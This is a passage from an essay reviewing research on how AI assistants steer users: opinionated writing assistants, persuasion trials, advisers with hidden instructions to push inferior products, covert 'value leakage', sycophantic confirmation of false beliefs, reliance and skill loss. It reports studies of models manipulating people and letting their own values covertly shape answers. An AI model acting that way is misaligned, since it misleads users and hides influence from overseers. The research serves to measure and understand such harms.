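Two later Cornell experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants, covered more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and standardised testing in schools. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or telling others afterwards, did not reduce the shift. This suggests that labelling an assistant as biased won't be enough, since a user who knows about the bias still doesn't know what she would have written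 without the assistant.

The same experiments included people who read similar arguments as ordinary text, without the writing assistant. Their attitudes moved less, so part of the effect came from writing with the suggestions on the screen, not just from the information in them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. While people who write alone search their memories for something to say, those who write with an opinionated assistant spend more of their effort judging and elaborating on what it proposes, which the paper calls reactive writing.

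Someone writing about the death penalty reads his assistant's suggestion about deterrence, finds it reasonable, and adds an example. He has approved every sentence and may believe all of it. Without the suggestion, he might have started from a trial he followed years ago. Now the trial never comes to mind, much as the purchasing manager never sees the firms her assistant dropped from the list.

These experiments measured attitudes minutes after a short writing task, on questions about which many people hold mild views. They don't show that years of assisted email would change anyone's political views.

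### Persuasion, personal advice and hidden aims

Political persuasion is the best-studied case because opinions are easy to measure and the stakes are obvious. In a 2025 study in *Science* led by the UK AI Security Institute, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. The models changed people's minds, and how developers trained and prompted them mattered more than their size. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual helped much less.

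The successful models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Learning facts is a good reason to change one's mind, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A reader given twenty statistics in ten minutes can't check them, and a false one may be as persuasive as a true one.

Another group at the Institute, Luettgau and colleagues, ran a 2025 trial in which a representative British sample of 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with it, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Their well-being was no better afterwards than that of people who had chatted with the model about lighter matters.

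The trial shows that people act on such advice after the conversation, which the political experiments can't show. But the 75% doesn't measure the assistant's influence, because a man who sees a doctor about his knee after his assistant tells him to may have been going anyway. The trial did not give some people the opposite advice, for good reason, so it has no flip rate.

In ordinary use, people may not know what an assistant is trying to achieve. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that tested this with 233 people. The participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option,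 and a third had the same instruction plus established techniques of influence.

Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best. The worse options included a product that didn't exist, a product that locked the buyer into a subscription and, for the emotional problems, avoidance or self-blame. The misaligned advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

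Most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% said so of the two misaligned advisers, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% said so of one misaligned adviser, almost the same as the neutral adviser's 87.2%. A company that relied on such ratings would have had trouble telling which of the two was working against its users. Sharma and colleagues found the same weakness in ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

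*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is a much larger study. More than 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers attached real stakes to some choices to observe behaviour as well as opinions. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how far people's beliefs and actions changed.

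When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics and changed what participants believed and did. The results differed between topics and countries, so a model that seems harmless in conversations about health may be harmful in those about finance. How often the model used these tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. An auditor who judged assistants by counting threats and guilt trips in transcripts could therefore overestimate or underestimate their influence on people.

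*KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds* reports on an experiment at the University of Bayreuth in which 3,700 people chose between equity funds. AI advice could lead them to better funds or to worse ones. Ignoring all such advice would protect people from bad recommendations, but they would also lose the benefit of good ones.

None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will be little better than trained people at such harmful persuasion. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues comes close to testing this, but it included no human salesman for comparison, and its participants rated products without buying them. Even if the prediction is right, it is limited comfort, because an AI assistant can talk to far more people than a trained salesman can.

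### Leans that nobody assigned

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers made the assistant lean towards a particular view. If ordinary assistants had no lean, the danger shown in these experiments would arise only when somebody tampered with an assistant.

In the Greenfields trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues also ran the agent on the same task without telling it which side to take. It made the same five choices in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick, so it had a strong default on questions with more than one defensible answer. This check doesn't show how hard an uninstructed agent would press its default on a person. It might mention the other option more readily than the agents that were told to take a side.

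Most defaults of this kind are probably dull, such as habitually using whichever statistical method is most fashionable. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines a more pointed possibility, stated as a finding in its full title, that a model's own values silently shape its answers. The paper defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer contrary to the user's stated or implied wishes. "Values" here means preferences that follow from a broad principle, such as favouring whatever benefits the world, or whatever benefits Anthropic. The paper does not assume that a model pursues these values everywhere.

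The test uses sets of prompts that are identical except for one detail that should not matter, such as which AI company the prompt mentions (in a task called AI Bubble) or the threshold rule that governs a bet (in Donation Bet). If the model's answers change with the detail, the detail is influencing the model. The coin-flip trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues followed the same logic, but it varied the agent and observed people.

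An assistant could mislead a purchasing manager even if no seller has paid it to. Suppose she asks for the cheapest reliable hinges without mentioning the environment, and the assistant rates one firm's reliability a little higher because the firm uses recycled steel. She may approve of recycled steel, but she asked about reliability, and the assistant has let something else affect its answer without telling her.

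*Value Leakage* calls the leakage covert if someone who took the model's statements at face value would believe the answer was unbiased. An assistant that favoured firms using recycled steel but explained its ranking entirely in terms of delivery times would meet this definition. If it instead wrote "I have favoured firms that use recycled steel", the manager would know about the preference and could tell it to stop. The researchers used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify what the models disclosed.

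A negative result is harder to interpret. If a model gives the same answer whichever company the prompt mentions, it may be keeping its values out of the answer, or it may have no preference about which company does well. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity. The method is therefore better at finding particular leaks than at showing that an assistant has none, and anyone using it has to guess which details to vary.

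Value leakage also doesn't include every lean. The Greenfields agent's default wouldn't count if the user had no preference between the measures and the agent was only following convention, though that default could still determine what the board hears.

### Equally good reasons on the other side

None of this would matter much if people were only following good arguments. An analyst uses her judgement well if she changes her measure because she learns from an agent that yield per hectare leaves out the cost of fertiliser.

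As with the purchasing manager and the fifth firm on her list, the important question is whether the analyst would have followed an equally good case for the other option. If so, the outcome depended on which case she happened to hear and had little to do with the merits of the two measures. The coin-flip design comes close to testing this, because the agent made an honest case for whichever side it drew, and for most of the choices the opposite argument would have succeeded too.

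This is harmless when two options are equally good. A diner who likes two restaurants equally loses nothing if an app picks one, even though her flip rate is 100%. At Greenfields, the two options were equally defensible as statistics, but they may not have served the board's aims equally well. If the board cared about its members' profits, an analyst who let a coin choose yield per hectare would have served it badly. The analyst's best response was to notice the toss-up and tell the board that the answer was 6% by one measure and 1.9% by the other, so that the report didn't depend on a coin flip.

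A better reply is that something arbitrary would have settled these choices anyway. Without an agent, an analyst might have used the method her first supervisor taught her, and that method isn't obviously more her own than one an agent argued for. This is a fair reason not to treat all 72 points as a loss. The trial measured how much the agent's lean changed the choices, but not how well they would otherwise have reflected anyone's considered aims. The 11 analysts who worked alone are too few, and too different, to provide that measure.

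Neither reply applies to the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, because one option was better by design. People who moved towards a product that doesn't exist were not choosing between equally good options. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence than the Greenfields trial that an assistant can lead people away from what they want. The Greenfields trial better shows how much an honest assistant can determine people's judgements.

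People can also agree with an assistant's choice but disagree with its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two by building three advisers around each participant's values. One matches both the decision those values favour and the reasons for it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. Participants see the advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas, and later choose which adviser, if any, they would consult, let draft a message or let act for them. The difference between matching decisions and matching reasons matters most when the assistant acts for someone. The manager's assistant might pick her favourite hinge firm because it is cheap, while she likes the firm because it delivers on time. She would notice no problem until a cheaper, slower firm appeared and the assistant ordered from it.

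Counting who makes each decision doesn't show how much the assistant influenced it. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do in about 400,000 coding sessions, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). But an analyst who types "use yield per hectare" just after her agent has argued for it could well be counted as having made that decision.

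Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner, who works with data, wants to be able to explain, before he signs an analysis, why its choices fit the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. The trial didn't test either remedy. Warnings failed in the Cornell experiments, which is a reason to test these remedies before relying on them, but a good argument for the other side, unlike a warning, shows people the particular option they would otherwise have overlooked.

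## Does reliance grow, and do people lose the ability to check?

Experiments with assistants that lean toward one view show short-term effects. The view that assistants accumulate influence requires a slower loop, in which good advice leads people to delegate more, check less, lose practice and so depend more on the advice. Companies can see the start of such a loop in their records of what people ask for. The loss of ability is harder to see, because a chat log can look the same whether someone can no longer write a difficult letter or would just rather not.

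### What people ask for now

People use ChatGPT more in the months after they sign up. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers a sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

The figure for tasks could hardly have gone down, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried. Someone who made one picture in November was still counted in May as using ChatGPT for pictures. The records also stop at the end of May, so only people who joined by the end of November could reach the six-month mark. A user who sends three follow-up questions about a pension may be relying on ChatGPT more than one who sends none, or may be checking its answers more carefully.

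*Rise of the AI refuseniks* (Nield, 2026) reports one sign of movement the other way. In a survey by TechRadar's publisher, Future, heavy daily use of AI fell by 31% in a year, and people's concerns included privacy and over-dependence. A publisher's own survey is weaker evidence than OpenAI's server records, but both could be right, because OpenAI measured new users and long-standing ones may be cutting back.

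The subjects have changed too. Each month OpenAI has a language model sort a million messages from adults on individual plans. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the results:

| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
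| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness, has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. It took the lead mainly because writing's share shrank, so its lead doesn't show that people have moved from getting help with their writing to letting AI run their lives. Excluding programming, maths and data analysis, practical guidance slipped from 30.2% of the remaining requests to 29.5%. OpenAI's data omit company accounts and its coding agent, Codex, where much of the technical work presumably went.

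The mix of users also changed. Users aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of requests in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from those aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. So the figures can't show that individual users switched from asking for drafts to asking for advice. But ChatGPT has grown so much that even if advice makes up the same share of requests, people ask for much more of it than they did two years ago.

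OpenAI's 2025 paper on the same subject can't be used to extend the series backwards either. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI has enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months. A chart joining the two sources would show personal use falling from above 70% of requests in June 2025 to 67.8% in September 2026, but within the new series it rose from 48.4% to 67.8%.

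Requests for help with judgement stand out more clearly at work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of Americans' work-related requests in early 2026, more than any other activity. Advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. The categories come from a government database of job activities and are broad, so the 21.6% could include both a manager asking ChatGPT to choose a supplier and a colleague asking why a spreadsheet won't add up.

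People using ChatGPT at work are more than twice as likely as people using it elsewhere to have it produce something, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Outside work, people still mostly ask it for information. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that tasks from outside a worker's usual occupation can become a recurring part of their AI use.

### Who sets the direction

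A request for help with a decision doesn't reveal who ended up making it. Research on conversations with Claude comes closer.

In a pilot that began in spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups study its usage data. Its tool has Claude answer a researcher's question about every conversation and shows the researcher only the totals. A Stanford laboratory used it on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

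The same laboratory found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, while Claude assisted. They usually adapted what it produced rather than using it word for word, though they varied in how much of it they understood. They often ran into problems, such as Claude misreading a request, and resolving these tended to make them clearer about what they wanted. An assistant that always guessed right would remove those chances to reconsider.

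These findings give some support to people who think users remain in charge, but they leave out the most important figure, which is the share of consequential conversations that people direct. If half of all conversations are consequential and people direct three quarters of all conversations, that share could be anywhere from half, if all the undirected conversations are consequential, to 100%, if they are all trivial.

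The totals also depend on how a researcher words the question. Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. The outside groups tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there went wrong on the real data. Anthropic could not veto unwelcome findings, but it left out customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those who connect their own software to Claude. The sample therefore misses much of how offices use Claude.

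Anthropic analyzed who made the decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took around ten actions in response to a typical prompt, and more than a hundred in response to some.

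This is close to the division of labour that Narayanan compares to operating a crane, though a person who adopts the agent's suggestion may get credit for the decision. The figure is also an average over seven months, so it can't show whether people's share of the planning is shrinking.

People who seemed to understand their task better handed over more work with each instruction. Claude rated each person's apparent understanding on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output, while an expert's led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. Novices reached verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7%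 for everyone else.

Expertise here meant knowledge of the problem rather than programming skill. An accountant who had never programmed in Python counted as an expert if she could tell Claude which reconciliation rules a script had to enforce and catch the case it got wrong at the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

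This complicates the idea that delegation is a step towards losing control, but it also shows that people could get worse at directing an assistant if delegation wears away their knowledge of the subject. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a purchasing manager whose knowledge of hinges slipped from excellent to decent might lose little. If she slipped to a beginner's level, she would be much worse at getting the assistant to do what she wanted.

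The measure is somewhat circular. Claude judged people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and by whether they corrected it or it corrected them, so the result is close to finding that sessions go better when people check well. That is good evidence that checking has some value, but it doesn't show whether the same people checked less in April than in October.

### Conversations that could lead people astray

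Most conversations with an assistant are harmless, and averages can hide the ones that aren't. Sharma and colleagues went looking for these in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for three kinds of distortion:

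| Distortion of | How it could arise | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms or supplies something false | Claude agrees that the government is plotting against the user |
| Value judgements | The user hands over moral questions | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions that express values | The user outsources decisions in many areas of life |

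Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every case except the severe ones. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

They also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't harm anyone in themselves but could make harm more likely. These are treating Claude as an authority, becoming emotionally attached to it, needing it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example after a bereavement or in a mental health crisis. Conversations in which these factors were stronger generally had more potential for distortion and more signs that it had happened.

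Severe cases were rare. Claude could have severely distorted a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It could have severely distorted value judgements or actions less often, though still in more than one in 10,000 conversations for each. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. At the same rate, an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day could severely distort a user's beliefs in about 76,000 of them.

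The rate of moderate or severe cases varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Studies of coding, where people seem most firmly in charge, are therefore weak evidence that people stay in charge when they use AI for help with relationships.

In the cases of distorted belief, Claude seldom invented things. More often it agreed emphatically with what the user already thought, frequently about what a third person was thinking. Most of these conversations escalated as each confirmation became the basis for the next claim. When people delegated actions, the requests were more ordinary. They asked what to text someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. They then came back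 for the next messages. In most such conversations the stakes stayed level, so within a single conversation people usually kept delegating decisions of similar size.

Users mostly asked for this treatment and rarely objected to it. This is equally consistent with the view that people still choose how much to delegate and the view that they have come to rely on the assistant when they make choices.

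Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found that people had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which would be about 720 of the 1.5 million, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once, and some of them wrote "It wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those kept their beliefs. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement.

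These rates are probably too low. A case counted only if the person revealed it in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell Claude. But the ratings of potential include many conversations that did no harm. All the figures are for Claude, and other assistants and their users may differ.

The number of people affected also depends on how the severe conversations are spread across users, which a rate per conversation doesn't show. If each conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of severe potential to distort beliefs, someone who has 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one. But the conversations are surely not independent, and a small number of people in serious trouble may account for most of the severe ones. Their risk would then be very high, and the typical user's close to zero. Sharma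 and colleagues looked at each conversation by itself, so researchers would have to follow individual users to find out.

### Why the rise has no clear cause

Sharma and colleagues also tracked change over time, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also rose in the summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

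Self-reinforcing reliance would produce a rise like this, but other changes could also explain it. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the rate climbed gradually over several months. People talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. More people appeared vulnerable, perhaps because they had become more willing to confide in Claude, or because different people were leaving ratings.

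Better models could have raised the rate without any increase in the number of risky conversations. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 are risky and 300 are complaints that Claude got something wrong. If improvements cut the complaints to 100, only 800 conversations remain, and the risky share rises from 3% to 3.75%. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

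The evidence is stronger that users rate risky conversations more highly. This held across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people enjoy talking about relationships more than about software. Users who like such conversations have a reason to come back, but the ratings don't show whether they did, because that would require following the same people over time.

### What happens without the assistant

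Researchers have to take the assistant away to find out whether people are losing skills. But an immediate drop in performance is weak evidence of lost skill, since anyone does worse without a useful tool. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) separates this drop from the effect of earlier AI use on how well people later do on new problems unaided, compared with people who practised another way.

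Whether an assistant appears to help or hinder learning depends on the comparison group. Suppose three groups of trainee buyers judge unfamiliar quotations without help, a month after a training period. Those who trained with an assistant get 70% right, those who trained without one get 75%, and those who had no training get 65%. Training with the assistant helped, but less than training without it. These scores can't show whether anyone lost skill, because that would require a test before the training as well.

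*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

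That gap was partly an artefact of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second, larger experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test of basic skill taken beforehand. The difference in problems solved shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, which chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant.

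How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

| How people worked in the second experiment | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked the assistant for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had the assistant but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |
| Had no assistant | 77% | 7% |

The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about a task that paid the same whatever they did. The effect appeared within about 15 minutes, so it shows that copying answers is a poor way to practice, not that anyone's ability to handle fractions had decayed. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse and gave up more once the assistant was gone.

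Longer studies of students point the same way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that in a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The paper's own analysis covers millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. This finding comes from comparing problems and settings where students could turn to a chatbot more or less easily, not from an experiment.

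Trattner also describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. They estimate that students who started using AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance examinations. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought they were improving. The estimate relies on the assumption that students who started using AI at different times were otherwise comparable, which may not be true if those who were falling behind started first.

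Students are still learning their skills, but the loop also depends on people losing skills they already have, and there is less evidence of that. The best-known case comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Their clinics introduced AI that helps to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

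If the AI caused that fall, it matters more here than any result about fractions, because a doctor needs the same skill to notice what the AI has missed. But as Trattner stresses, this was a before-and-after comparison, and it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. For instance, the clinics might have seen different patients or sent the harder examinations to the rooms without AI. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never had the AI would rule out such explanations.

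Shen and Tamkin found that people learning to program with an unfamiliar software library mastered less of it if they had AI assistance. In a task involving a series of decisions, Karny and colleagues found that people benefited from assistance, but found no later loss of skill and no learning that carried over. The form of help also matters. Buçinca and colleagues had an AI recommend exercises, and people did better unaided straight afterwards if its explanations contrasted one choice with another than if they justified only the AI's own choice.

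Very few studies directly test people's ability to check claims. The closest is a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner describes, in which people judged whether claims were true before, during and after talking to an AI. They were more accurate with the AI's help. But their unaided accuracy at the start of each session did not detectably improve over the four weeks, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI fell from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so the decline might have happened because participants grew tired of judging claims.

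Dependence can be emotional as well. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who spent more time on it reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence at the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but each person decided how long to use it, so lonelier people may have used it for longer. People who are emotionally dependent on an assistant can still check its answers.

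### How much of the loop researchers have found

Parts of the loop are well established. New users do more with ChatGPT as the months pass, and people give Claude work that has real consequences. Randomised trials show that people who let an assistant do their exercises learn less, at least in mathematics, reading and programming.

Other parts are consistent with the data but not established by it. A loop would produce the rise in risky conversations, but so would a change in who leaves ratings. The endoscopists may have lost some skill because they used AI, or something else may have changed in their clinics. There is good reason to expect people to check less as advice gets better, and the analysts in the Greenfields trial questioned their agent too little. But none of the usage records show the same people checking less over time. In the coding sessions, many people still directed the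 AI, and those who knew their subject did so better.

No one has tested whether weaker skills in turn lead people to delegate more. Liu and colleagues' participants gave up more readily once the assistant was gone, which hints that they might. But the experiment ended there, so it is unknown whether those who had copied answers would have asked for more answers if the assistant had come back.

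## Does the influence add up across users and institutions?

Assistants could sway many individual choices without changing society much. If they persuade one buyer to choose cheap hinges and the next to choose durable ones, the effects cancel out and the hinge market stays the same. But a firm takes over the market if every buyer hears a good case for it. The outcome depends on how far people follow their assistants' advice, how many different assistants they use, and how often those assistants favor the same choices.

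### Adding up many small pushes

Suppose people would otherwise split evenly between two options, but 86% choose whichever option their assistant favours, the rate in the Greenfields trial. If everyone uses the same assistant, the share choosing its favoured option rises from 50% to 86%.

Suppose the same people are divided equally among four assistants, each equally likely to favour either option, whatever the other three do. One time in eight, all four favour the same option and the total shifts by 36 points. Half the time, they split three to one and the total shifts by 18 points. Otherwise they split evenly and the total doesn't move. The typical shift, measured as the root mean square (the square root of the average squared shift), is 18 points. For k equally popular assistants with independent leans, it is 36/√k.

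Real assistants' leans are unlikely to be independent, because companies train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Let r be the correlation between the leans of any two assistants, so that r is 0 if the leans are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The typical shift is then:

36 × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With four assistants and r at 0.5, the typical shift is about 28 points. New competitors raise k, which shrinks only the second term, so even an unlimited number of them would leave a shift of 25 points.

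The 86% comes from one trial in which the agents were told to argue for a side, so this arithmetic illustrates how individual influence adds up but doesn't estimate how much there is. It also assumes that everyone consults an assistant about the question. If only one person in ten does, a shift of 36 points becomes 3.6. The arithmetic also covers only one question. Assistants might move people towards higher taxes on one question and lower taxes on the next, which would shift opinion on both without an overall trend. A steady drift would require the assistants' leanings to share a theme, such as caution or the interests of the company that owns the assistant.

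People also rarely split evenly. Suppose 80% would choose option A without an assistant, and the flip rate is 72 points as before. An assistant that favours A would raise A's share only from 80% to 94%, but would cut the minority from 20% to 6%. An assistant that always recommended the popular choice could therefore look harmless in the totals while removing most of the dissent.

### How many assistants people use

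At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market by number of users, Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%, while no other assistant reached 5%, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Because the shares are so unequal, the market offers only about as much variety as 3.2 equally popular assistants would (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). People also spent nearly 90% of their time in mobile assistant apps on ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

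The table shows the formula's results for the May shares, for four assistants with equal shares, and for an unlimited number of small assistants. All figures are typical shifts in percentage points.

| Correlation between leans (r) | Four equal assistants | Market shares of May 2026 | Unlimited small assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 29 | 25 |
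| 0.75 | 32 | 33 | 31 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Competition among assistants has grown quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports Similarweb figures on website visits, which imply that the market went from the equivalent of 1.6 assistants with equal shares to 2.7 in twelve months. If the assistants' leans were independent, that change would cut the typical shift from 28 points to 22, but if they were correlated at r = 0.5, it would cut the shift only from 32 to 30. People also use more than one assistant, and EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out* describes users moving freely between them. A second opinion helps most when it might differ from the first, so the benefit of having and using several assistants depends heavily on r.

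### How alike their answers are

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave every model they tested 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make and collected 50 answers to each. They used software to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, then scored how similar pairs of answers were. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

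In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team collected answers from people, and without those nobody can say whether the models are unusually alike. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users can increase the variety themselves.

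*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problem of scoring similarity by asking 105 models for single words. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when told to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when told to pick any word. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Models that did not give the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common, so mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories compared with earlier research in which people named examples of a category. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models' choices remained more alike than people's even when the models had an incentive to differ.

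An assistant's tendency to mention oaks harms nobody, and models seem to differ more on questions where values matter. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that leading models ranked clinical values quite differently, although each model was highly consistent with itself. Across many users, these differences would partly cancel out, reducing the overall influence. They help less when a patient consults only one assistant, because the patient hears the same priorities every time.

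Studies of models' mistakes report a much higher correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to put probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure shouldn't be used as r (doing so would give four equal assistants a typical shift of 33 points), because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said roughly 50% to everything would always miss in the same direction, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly even if they shared no bias.

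r may rise as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that apparent excess agreement can almost disappear if the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. None of these studies measured r for choices like those at Greenfields, where both options are defensible and somebody acts on the answer. I think the evidence suggests that r is high for trivial defaults, lower for moral priorities, and somewhere in between for analytical choices.

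### Whether people's own work is converging

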